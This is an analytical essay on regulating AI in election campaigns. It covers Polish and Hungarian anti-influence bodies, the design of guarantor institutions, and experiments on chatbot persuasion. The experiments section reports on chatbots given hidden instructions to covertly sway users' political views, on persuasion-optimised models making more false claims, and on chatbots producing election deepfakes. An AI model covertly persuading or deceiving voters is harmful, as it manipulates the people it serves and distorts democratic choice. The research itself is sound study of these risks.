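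The chairman can also use his power only against a named party. The newspaper pointed out that deceptive material can spread through supporters, anonymous pages and supposedly independent groups, and that labels will not stop foreign governments. Israel's State Comptroller found that in March 2026 the country still had no comprehensive policy on foreign influence campaigns and no authority to coordinate a response.

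The circularity problem hardly affected the new labelling duty, because the Knesset that passed it was elected on 1 November 2022, before AI-generated video played any real part in Israeli campaigns. According to IsraelInfo's *ЦИК обязал маркировать предвыборную агитацию, созданную ИИ*, the committee itself initiated the law, which makes it less likely that one party designed it for its own benefit. The next Knesset will not have this advantage, because its members will have been elected after a campaign full of such videos. With an ordinary majority, they can change the labelling duty, Section 7A and the way Israel chooses the committee's chairman, whereas in Germany changing the rules on party bans takes two thirds of both chambers.

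## Poland and Hungary: state bodies against foreign influence

In 2023 the governing parties of Poland and Hungary each created a public body to investigate foreign influence on politics. The laws let the government's side choose every member, whereas Israel's elections committee has a partisan majority but includes the opposition. Neither body dealt specifically with AI, but a government may well set up something similar to stop cross-border operations such as Storm-1516, which used AI to help fill fake German news sites. Voters have since removed both governments, so we can see what the two bodies did and how easily a new majority could get rid of them.

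### Poland's commission on Russian influence

Law and Justice (PiS), a nationalist and conservative party, had governed Poland since 2015. In April 2023 its majority in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, voted to create a commission on Russian influence over the country's internal security between 2007 and 2022. The opposition-controlled Senate rejected the law, but the Sejm overrode it in May. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, signed the law on 29 May, with an election due in the autumn.

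The Sejm would elect the nine members, and the prime minister would pick the chairman from among them. The commission could summon witnesses and decide whether an official had harmed Poland's interests under Russian influence. The law defined such influence very loosely. The commission could then cancel the official's past decisions, withdraw his security clearance and ban him for up to ten years from posts that involved spending public money. A banned politician could still have stood for parliament but would hardly have been able to serve as prime minister. The commission combined the roles of investigator, prosecutor and judge, whereas German law separates the applicant from the judge in party-ban cases.

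An official could appeal only to an administrative court, which checks whether an authority followed the law and does not normally make its own findings of fact. The sanction applied during the appeal, so a politician banned in September could have won his case a year later, long after the election.

Opponents called the law "Lex Tusk". Donald Tusk, the leader of the largest opposition party, had been prime minister from 2007 to 2014, and PiS had long accused him of being too accommodating to Moscow, especially over gas contracts. PiS correctly replied that the review period included seven years of its own government, but the commission members it elected would decide which years to examine. The commission's first report was due by 17 September, four weeks before the election on 15 October.

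The Polish law drew an unusually strong reaction. The US State Department warned that the law could be misused to interfere with free elections, and on 4 June hundreds of thousands of people marched in Warsaw. On 8 June the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an infringement procedure, which it uses to make member states comply with EU law. The Commission argued that the law violated the principle of democracy, the ban on retroactive punishment and the right to effective protection by the courts.

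Duda had already proposed an amendment, four days after signing the law. It removed the bans, kept members of parliament off the commission and let people appeal to an ordinary court. The commission could still declare that someone who had acted under Russian influence was unfit for public duties. The amended version became law in early August, and the Sejm elected the nine members on 30 August. The opposition refused to take part and put forward no candidates.

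The commission published nothing before the vote. PiS won the most seats but lost its majority. On 29 November, with a PiS caretaker government still in office, the commission recommended that Tusk and four of his former ministers not hold posts responsible for state security. The new majority in the Sejm dismissed all nine members the same day, and Tusk became prime minister two weeks later. The EU procedure had not reached a court by then.

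So no legal safeguard stopped the original commission. PiS backed down after protests and foreign criticism, and then ran out of time. A government facing fewer protests or with more time before the election might have used the ban.

In May 2024, after a Polish judge fled to Belarus, Tusk set up his own commission on Russian and Belarusian influence between 2004 and 2024. The government chose its members, and General Jarosław Stróżyk, the head of military counterintelligence, led it. It could not punish anyone, so it was much less dangerous than the first version of the PiS commission. But Tusk created it less than three weeks before the European Parliament election of 9 June. In October the commission asked prosecutors to investigate Antoni Macierewicz, a former PiS defence minister. The accusation may have been justified, but PiS voters had as little reason to trust this commission as Tusk's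 voters had to trust the PiS one.

### Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party passed its sovereignty protection law in December 2023, within three weeks of submitting it, which left little time for consultation, according to ECNL's *Silencing critical voices in the name of national sovereignty protection* (2023). The governing parties said they needed the law to counter undue foreign interference, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Orbán Government Uses ‘Sovereignty Protection Authority’ to Target Opposition*. They had some grounds for concern, because an American organisation had sent the opposition a large sum during the 2022 election campaign.

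One part of Hungary's sovereignty law punished banned foreign financing of election campaigns with up to three years in prison, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Hungary's sovereignty law threatens free debate, says rights watchdog*. This part caused little dispute. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, considered limits on foreign campaign money consistent with international standards, as the Council of Europe's *Hungary* explains.

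The other part set up the Sovereignty Protection Office, which started work on 1 February 2024. The prime minister nominated its president, and the head of state appointed him for a renewable six-year term, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Sovereignty Protection Act breaches EU law* (2024). The first president, Tamás Lánczi, would have stayed until 2030, well into the next parliament. Under *Act LXXXVIII of 2023* (2023), the Office investigated attempts to represent interests, reported annually on the state of national sovereignty and could propose new laws on the subject.

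According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026), the Office was to identify people and organisations whose work for foreign interests, particularly with foreign support, might influence democratic processes and the will of voters. A newspaper that accepts a foreign grant and criticises the government could fit this description without breaking any law. The Office could demand any information, including personal data, pass it to other authorities and publish its findings.

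The Office could not fine anyone or close an organisation, but the law gave its targets no way to challenge its investigations and reports in court. The Constitutional Court accepted this restriction in November 2024. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, argued that the Office's investigations and reports created a climate of intimidation. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) describes the Office as a tool for targeting independent journalists, civil society groups and academics with foreign funding.

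In 2024 the Office began investigating the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, and the investigative news site Átlátszó. It then published a report that accused Átlátszó of spying and spreading disinformation. Átlátszó sued, and in December 2025 a Budapest court found the accusations wrong. In May 2026 an appeal court set that judgment aside and sent the case back, so there was still no final ruling about two years after the investigation began, and after an election.

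Some Hungarian organisations stopped applying for certain foreign grants or gave up ones they had already been awarded, and some toned down their criticism of the government. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Office, because the law that created it was Orbán's third of this kind. EU judges had struck down the first two, but EUobserver's *The EU Commission has blinked first* argued that civil society groups still feared them. A bill of May 2025 would have gone further by letting the government list organisations, on the Office's proposal, and cut off their foreign funding, but parliament never passed it.

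In March 2024 the Venice Commission recommended that Hungary repeal the law, as JURIST's *Venice Commission criticizes Hungary’s recent sovereignty protection law* (2024) reported. It pointed out that the law reached far beyond election campaigns and said the Office could not be considered independent. The Office called the opinion "biased, riddled with errors and politically motivated", according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian sovereignty protection office rejects Venice Commission report*.

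Other changes to Hungarian election law make the government's motives look worse. In June 2025 parliament abolished the limit on campaign spending in parliamentary elections. In December it banned proxy campaigning, in which an outside group campaigns on a party's behalf, but only if some of the money came from abroad. Groups that campaigned for Fidesz with only Hungarian money were free to continue. Anyone worried about hidden influence on voters would have had good reason to cover domestically funded groups too.

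### The case at the EU court

The European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Hungary in February 2024, announced in October that it would go to the EU Court of Justice, and filed the case on 4 December. Telex's *European Commission takes Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Act to European Court of Justice* (2024) lists the alleged violations, which include breaches of the principle of democracy and several fundamental rights. RECLAIM, an advocacy group, had urged the Commission in a published legal opinion to shorten the procedure and ask the court for interim measures, which can suspend a law while the judges consider it.

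On 12 February 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended that they find against Hungary. Hungary had argued that protecting its sovereignty was its own affair. Kokott replied that the Office's powers affected trade and funding across borders, which EU law governs. She accepted that states may act against foreign attempts to influence domestic politics, including disinformation, but found some of the Office's powers disproportionate. She reasoned that the threat of a public accusation could lead journalists to censor themselves, and that a duty to help identify anonymous sources increased that risk. She also found that the Office had too much freedom to process personal data, and that it was unclear whether it had to respect lawyer-client confidentiality.

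This opinion is useful for any future rule on AI-driven interference because it separates the aim from the means. A state may investigate coordinated foreign manipulation, but it needs precise limits on whose data it collects and whom it accuses. The opinion does not bind the judges, and the case was still pending in July 2026, when Hungary abolished the Office. By then the EU procedure had lasted almost two and a half years, longer than the Office had operated before the election.

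### How Hungary abolished the Office

According to Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026, winning 141 of the 199 seats on a record turnout of 79 percent. The Office did not keep Fidesz in power, but the size of the defeat could have hidden a considerable advantage. The Office did not do well at its official task either. It existed throughout the campaign, yet Wahl notes that Hungarian civil society groups recorded disinformation, manipulation of social media and attempts at foreign interference. Such a body can therefore be abused and also fail to act against a real threat.

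Tisza had promised to abolish the Office. Fidesz had written the Office into the constitution, so parliament first amended the constitution on 15 June, then repealed the law on the Office on 30 June by 135 votes to 44, with six abstentions. Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports that the justice ministry received the Office's assets but not its functions. Windisch's *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették* ("Passed in the morning, promulgated at night", 2026) reports that the president signed the repeal within hours and that it took effect in mid-July. Windisch adds that the Office, which had a budget of more than six billion forints (about €17 million), had shown no visible activity since the election.

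The speed of the repeal depended on the size of Tisza's victory. The Office's founding law was one of Hungary's cardinal laws, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds majority, according to Német (2026), *Az Országgyűlés megszavazta a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal megszüntetését* ("Parliament votes to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office"). A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of all members, or 133 votes. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have had 132. Despite that comfortable majority, it could still have faced an Office under Orbán's nominee for four more years, unless the far-right Mi Hazánk, which abstained on the repeal, or some Fidesz members had helped. In Poland, an ordinary majority was enough to dismiss the commission in a single day.

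### Signs of self-entrenchment

Four features made abuse possible in one or both countries, and they did not contribute equally.

The vague grounds for action did the most damage. "Russian influence" and "constitutional identity" can cover almost any contact or opinion, so officials could choose a target first and find a reason afterwards. A law on AI could have the same defect if it empowered an agency to act against "manipulation of public opinion". Forbidding a defined act, such as publishing a forged recording of a candidate without a label, would be much safer, because officials can't claim that a politician they dislike broke the law where there is no forgery.

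Fidesz and PiS could use the vague wording against their opponents because their majorities let them choose who would interpret it without outside support. If the opposition had held half the seats on the Polish commission, it would probably have blocked a ban on Tusk, even under the same definition of influence.

Late or missing court review mattered most for sanctions that would have taken effect immediately, like the Polish bans. But Hungary's Office harmed its targets without any sanctions, since an official accusation of spying drives away a newspaper's readers and donors. An election agency with only the power to "inform the public" can also do serious damage if it wrongly calls a video a deepfake, or a campaign foreign, in the last week before a vote. Lawmakers may overlook this risk when they create such an agency. People it names should be able to go to court quickly.

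The timing of a measure is the weakest evidence of bad faith. Foreign interference and deepfakes are both most likely shortly before a vote, so an honest agency will also be busiest then. It is more suspicious if the body and its powers are new. Poland created its commission in the election year and gave it a deadline four weeks before the vote. A regulator that has applied the same rules through several elections does not raise this suspicion.

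Lawmakers can test a proposal by imagining their worst opponents in charge of it. PiS should have worried that Tusk's majority could fill the commission and examine the years when PiS governed, but it seems to have assumed that it would win the election.

### Guarantor institutions

Defenders of regulation reply that these bodies were badly designed on purpose, and that a state can build independent ones. The American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet develops this idea in *The New Fourth Branch* (2021). In the classic theory of the separation of powers, parliament checks the government. Tushnet argues that political parties undermine this check, because members of the governing party have little interest in exposing their own ministers. Courts are more independent, but they wait for cases and are not equipped to run an election or trace money. Many newer constitutions therefore add a branch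 that includes electoral commissions, anti-corruption agencies and auditors.

In *Guarantor Institutions* (2021), the constitutional theorist Tarunabh Khaitan defines a guarantor institution as a body that exists to give a credible and lasting guarantee to a particular constitutional norm that does not enforce itself. A norm does not enforce itself when those with the power to break it also have reasons to do so. The rule that elections must be fair is an example, because those in power always have something to gain from unfair elections. Khaitan wants each body designed for its norm, which is a reason not to put one agency in charge of AI, foreign money and political loyalty.

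Four safeguards are common. Cross-party appointment prevents any single party from choosing the members. Staggered terms prevent any one parliament from replacing them all. A narrow remit limits the body to tasks that the law describes in advance. Court review lets anyone affected challenge a decision, ideally before it takes effect. Most systems also protect members from dismissal, a protection the Polish commission lacked.

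If a commission had nine members serving single nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year, a majority that governed for four years would fill four seats, one short of control. This would also limit the circularity problem. If AI deceived voters in one election, the parliament they elected would choose at most four of the nine members, and earlier parliaments would have chosen the rest.

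South Africa's Electoral Commission shows that such a body can work. A panel led by the country's most senior judge interviews candidates and gives parliament a list, a committee with members from all the main parties nominates from it, and the president makes the appointments. In 2024 the commission ran an election in which the African National Congress lost its thirty-year majority, and the party accepted the result. The ANC had governed throughout the commission's existence and could probably have put more pressure on it, so the party's restraint also deserves some credit.

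The first of critics' two objections is that governments can capture guarantor institutions too. Hungary's Office had most of the formal features of such an institution, including a place in the constitution, nominal independence, a fixed term and a constitutional good to protect. Cross-party appointment also fails if one party is large enough. Fidesz won 54 percent of the vote in 2022 and 135 of the 199 seats, so it could satisfy any two-thirds rule alone. Staggered appointments fail if one party stays in power long enough. Fidesz governed for sixteen years and would have filled every seat of the hypothetical nine-member commission. A better rule would reserve half the seats for opposition parties, whatever their share of parliament.

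When a party has captured a state body, the safeguards for the body's independence protect the party's appointees. Tisza faced this problem across the Hungarian state. In June and July 2026 parliament ended the terms of the Media Council, which oversees broadcasting, and of the president of the republic. It also reintroduced a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen. Tisza can say that these people owed their posts to Fidesz, and Euronews' *Rule of law in Hungary shows radical change under Magyar, EU says* (2026) reports that the EU justice commissioner praised the government's first weeks. But in 2012 Orbán also removed judges by changing their retirement age, and the EU court condemned it. A future government could cite Tisza's example to dismiss officials who are independent. Hungary was also considering limits on court review for its new office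 for recovering state assets, which would repeat one of the worst features of the body it had just abolished.

No appointment rule can guarantee good members either. South Africa appointed two successive Public Protectors, or anti-corruption ombudsmen, under the same rules. One exposed the misuse of public money on President Jacob Zuma's private home. Courts set aside several of the next one's reports, and parliament removed her in 2023.

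The other objection is that electoral commissioners are unelected, and a body that voters cannot remove may impose its members' ideas about acceptable politics. The German theory of an unbroken chain of legitimation suggests a partial answer, since a detailed statute can make up for appointments that are only weakly tied to voters. A commission needs little political authority of its own to decide whether a recording is forged under a statute that defines forgery, but it would need a great deal to decide whether a campaign is unhealthy for democracy. Staggered terms and cross-party appointment cannot supply that authority.

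Equal representation also makes it harder for a body to make decisions. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to act, so neither party can use it against the other, but it often deadlocks on controversial cases. For AI, lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by letting a single expert or duty judge issue urgent orders about particular files, as Israel does with its committee chairman. The full commission would then confirm or cancel each order within days. Decisions about people, such as naming a candidate as a foreign agent, can wait for a cross-party majority and a court.

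## Experiments on AI and voters

The governments of Poland and Hungary set up bodies to fight foreign influence without having to show that it had changed anyone's vote. A parliament or court that wants better grounds for restricting AI needs to know roughly how large the danger is. Experiments with tens of thousands of people suggest that a chatbot can change many people's minds if they discuss politics with it, but that few people do so unprompted.

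### Conversations that researchers arranged

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a language model that argued for one of the two main candidates. In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, and then placed themselves again.

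*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, although Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts this figure at 2.3.

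The effects were much larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), where the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed the candidate they said they would vote for, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. AFP's *Studies* (2025) also quotes his warning that voting intentions are not votes. The American effect was probably smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump.

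The models persuaded people mainly by citing facts. When the researchers stopped them from doing so, the effect fell by 78 percent in Poland and by more than half in Canada. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A campaign that hid its purpose might persuade more people because they would not be on guard, or fewer because they would pay less attention.

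In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a second team, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. A model with ten times the computing power gained about 1.6 points. Further training mattered more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people have worried about personalised propaganda.

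Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it most persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its factual claims would be wrong.

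But the false claims seem to be a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A law against false AI content would therefore leave chatbots with most of their persuasive power. A law aimed at the few largest companies would also miss part of the problem, because a simple technique for picking the most persuasive reply made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

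Researchers disagree about whether conversation is much more persuasive than a written message. In the British experiments, talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Argyle et al. (2025) found little difference between a generic message and a conversation or a personalised text. The British result probably deserves more weight, at least for long conversations, because the sample was so large.

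### AI against debaters and canvassers

If human campaigners could do the same, there would be less reason to treat AI as a special threat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

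The AI's effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary people, 5.9 points larger than that of the canvassers and 4.6 points larger than that of the debaters. Forty-three debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but its effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally sent almost 300 words within a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. This let it fit about three times as many factual claims into a conversation as the shorter, slower version did.

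The participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt the other side had lied. This is a problem for any theory of democracy that relies on voters to sort good arguments from bad ones.

When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Most of a chatbot's effect in spring would therefore be gone by an autumn election, though a campaign could wait until the last week to use chatbots.

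Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses on actions such as signing petitions, and found that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that best moved people to act. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a shift in opinion as an equal shift in votes.

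### Chatbots in everyday use

These researchers all paid people to discuss politics with an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead studied what happens when people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. They built their own service, gave registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

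For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while one conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, support would have changed by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion and 21 after the open conversation.

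The 1-point estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes afterward, before it could fade.

The hidden persuasion failed partly because users rarely encountered it. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw it do so, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But users who encountered the arguments more often did not change their minds more.

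Users also rated the manipulated chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that manipulated its chatbot more heavily would risk losing customers, and outsiders could detect the manipulation by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

Election topics seem to be even rarer in normal use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

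The result doesn't prove that hidden persuasion is harmless, because the researchers tested cautious instructions on one issue and did not give the model extra training in persuasion. They expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where people's opinions are firmer, but concede that an effect of this size could matter in a close one.

### Accuracy, fakes and the liar's dividend

Chatbots that aren't designed to persuade people can also mislead them. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from four popular chatbots to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with the sources. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figure is probably out of date.

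More recent tests on election topics gave better results for text than for images. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, an American voting rights institute, gave six chatbots false claims about subjects such as rigged voting machines. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that all six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, and made only small factual errors.

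But every tool also produced convincing fakes on request, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. When the researchers asked the chatbots whether such images were real, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. Therefore, a voter who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious video can't rely on the answer.

Deepfakes do not seem to influence voters more than other falsehoods do. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that researchers tested deepfakes on 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found them about as deceptive as false text or audio. The technology has improved greatly since then. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which people found deepfakes at least as credible as real videos and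 were equally persuaded by both. The two findings are compatible, because a deepfake that works as well as a real video may still work no better than other falsehoods. They suggest that the best argument for a deepfake law is that deepfakes wrong the people they depict and the viewers they deceive, since their effect on election results may be no larger than that of other falsehoods.

The liar's dividend is harder to regulate because a politician needs no AI to call true evidence fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed participants reports of political scandals, and some also saw the politician dismiss the report as misinformation. The dismissal raised support for the politician when the report was written, but had little effect when it was a video.

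This research dates from before convincing AI video was common. Video may have lost some of its protective effect since then, as false accusations like the one in Oregon in October 2026 become easier to believe.

Labels could make this worse. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that when the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos, viewers trusted the labeled videos significantly less. If lawmakers require labels on harmless editing, they may teach voters to doubt genuine footage. This is a good reason for a labeling duty as narrow as Israel's, which covers only content that viewers could mistake for a real record.

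Voters could punish a party that deceives them, which would make a law less necessary. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested whether voters do this, in 2024 studies of more than 7,600 Americans. In a survey of 1,199 people, respondents disliked most uses of AI in campaigns and thought deceptive uses violated accepted norms.

In an experiment with 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents, researchers told some participants that one of the parties had used AI to deceive. The party's popularity did not fall significantly, even among its opponents. But learning about deceptive uses made people more likely to support strict regulation, including a ban on all AI development.

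A party that deceives voters with AI therefore keeps any benefit from the deception, while the public directs its anger at the technology. The governing party has little electoral reason to stop deceiving voters, and the easiest way for parliament to satisfy them is a broad ban that would also restrict campaigns that used AI honestly. Jungherr and colleagues recommend rules that target deception without restricting useful applications.

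### What happened in the elections of 2024 to 2026

Researchers know much more about how much AI material campaigns produced than about how it affected voters. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found only about $50,000 of AI advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project had counted 33 AI ads by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 in early September, with spending of just under $80 million. Spending reached $137 million in October. The project finds AI ads partly through news reports and disclaimers, so it certainly misses some, and better searching may explain part of the increase.

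OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, but nobody has shown how many voters read them.

There is much less evidence for claims about effects. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported on the midterms, in which Republicans lost heavily and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. His victory shows that a candidate can win despite such attacks, but not that the attacks had no effect, because nobody knows how much he would have won by without them.

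Indonesia's 2024 presidential election shows the same difficulty in a case where the AI video supported the winner. The party Golkar published an AI video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024). Suharto's former son-in-law Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar supported, then won with nearly 59 percent of the vote. The video is very unlikely to have decided the result, given how large his share was, but the result doesn't show how many votes the video won.

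Experts interviewed for PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gave new laws and technology companies' safeguards some of the credit for the calm American campaign of 2024. Meta, for example, required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. If the experts are right, the quiet election is partly evidence that restrictions work, rather than proof that they are unnecessary. But a quiet election alone does not show that restrictions succeeded, because the danger may have been small all along.

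Election results also make the effect of AI hard to measure. Each person votes once, in secret, after seeing thousands of messages over several months, and no second electorate goes through the same campaign without AI. Campaigns spend most where a race is close, so a simple comparison would make AI ads appear to cause close races. One expert recalled in Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) that the public did not have a good picture of interference in the 2016 American election until about 2018, and thought that 2024 might never get a comparable account. Personalised messages in encrypted chats are harder to trace than posts on a public page.

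### How much could AI move a result?

To connect the experiments to elections, one can multiply the share of voters whom the persuasion reaches by the change in the margin among those voters, which gives the change in the overall margin. If 10 percent of voters have a conversation that moves the margin among them by 4 points, the overall margin moves by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

A 4-point change in the margin requires only two people in every hundred to switch sides, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In an electorate of five million, a 0.4-point change is 20,000 votes. That would decide only very close races, such as the 2020 presidential contest in Georgia, which Joe Biden won by fewer than 12,000 votes out of about five million. It would not have changed the result of Poland's 2025 presidential election, where the margin was about 1.8 points.

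The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Voters reached | Change in margin among them (points) | Change in overall margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Two thirds of the effect fades before the vote | 10% | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 60% of the conversations favour one side and 40% the other | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Conversations are three times as effective | 10% | 12 | 1.2 |
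| A campaign reaches 30% of voters in a targeted district | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |

The estimate may be too high because people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than most people and harder to persuade. Most of the experiments also measured opinions right after a conversation, with no opponent responding.

However, AI's reach among voters could grow quickly. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. A summary is not a persuasive conversation, but if one company's summaries all favored the same side, no opposing campaign would cancel out the effect.

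The eight-week experiment gives a similar figure for hidden persuasion. A gain of 1 percentage point in support for one side changes the margin by 2 points, because the other side loses the same amount. If a fifth of the electorate used the manipulated chatbot, the overall margin would move by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. That would be a worrying amount of influence for one company, but the experiment could not exclude an effect of zero.

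Small shifts can also add up across seats. Suppose a parliament has 400 single-member seats, with winning margins spread evenly between 0 and 40 points. Only about four seats have margins below 0.4 points, and the party that benefits already holds perhaps half of them, so it gains about two seats. That gain would matter only if the majority were equally small.

An effect of 0.4 points is almost impossible to observe directly. Even if researchers could keep AI away from a random group of voters, they would need nearly a million people in each group to reliably detect the difference in how the groups voted. Surveying people before and after the campaign would require fewer people, but it would measure opinions instead of votes.

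### What a court or legislature can conclude

A court reviewing an election has to decide whether something went wrong in that election. The experiments give averages for volunteers in arranged conversations, and cannot show that a campaign changed the votes of specific people. The same gap was a problem in the debate about the evidence in Romania in 2024.

The experiments are more useful to a court asked to overturn a clear result. If the winner led by 5 points and a deceptive campaign reached 10 percent of voters, the campaign would have had to shift the margin among those voters by 50 points to erase the lead. Even the large effects in Canada and Poland, where about one in ten people switched, amount to a shift of only about 20 points. Judges could therefore reject many complaints with some confidence. In a race decided by half a point or less, they could say only that AI might have made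 the difference, as might many other things.

To pass a rule in advance, a legislature needs reasonable evidence of a real risk and a measure that fits it, not proof that AI has changed an election result. The evidence is strong enough to require AI companies and campaigns to disclose when a chatbot is working for a political client, because such chatbots consistently persuaded people in the experiments, and participants could not recognise false claims. It would also support regular outside checks of popular chatbots. It is too weak to justify a ban on AI in campaigns, because the largest effects come from long conversations about policy, whereas most of the AI money in the midterms went into advertisements, which have much smaller effects.

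### Should lawmakers wait for better evidence?

Lahmann and colleagues thought any intervention would have to rely on the precautionary principle. The argument for relying on it starts from the fact that proof of AI's harm to an election may come years later or not at all. By the time any proof comes, the winners will have governed for most of a term and may have rewritten the rules of the next campaign.

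The technology also changes faster than the research. Companies have already replaced the models in the 2025 experiments, and the next change in training might make a chatbot several points more persuasive without anyone outside the company noticing. A legislature that waits until it can measure the harm would therefore act only after an election had gone badly wrong. In the two-error model, *H* is the harm of an unchecked threat. If *H* includes a government that voters did not freely choose, even a small probability of that harm could justify acting.

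The reply is that restrictions carry unproven dangers too. Nobody can show in advance that a new power over campaign material will help incumbents stay in office, but Poland and Hungary both came close enough to this to make the risk serious. An entrenched government is also harder to reverse than a misleading campaign. A lawmaker who takes precautions against the unproven dangers of AI therefore has to take them against the dangers of restricting it.

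The argument also has no obvious limit, since governments could have used it to restrict radio, television and social media before anyone knew their effects. Even if AI did influence voters, restricting it would also prevent some good influence. Conversations with AI have weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and cheap AI tools can help small campaigns compete with rich ones.

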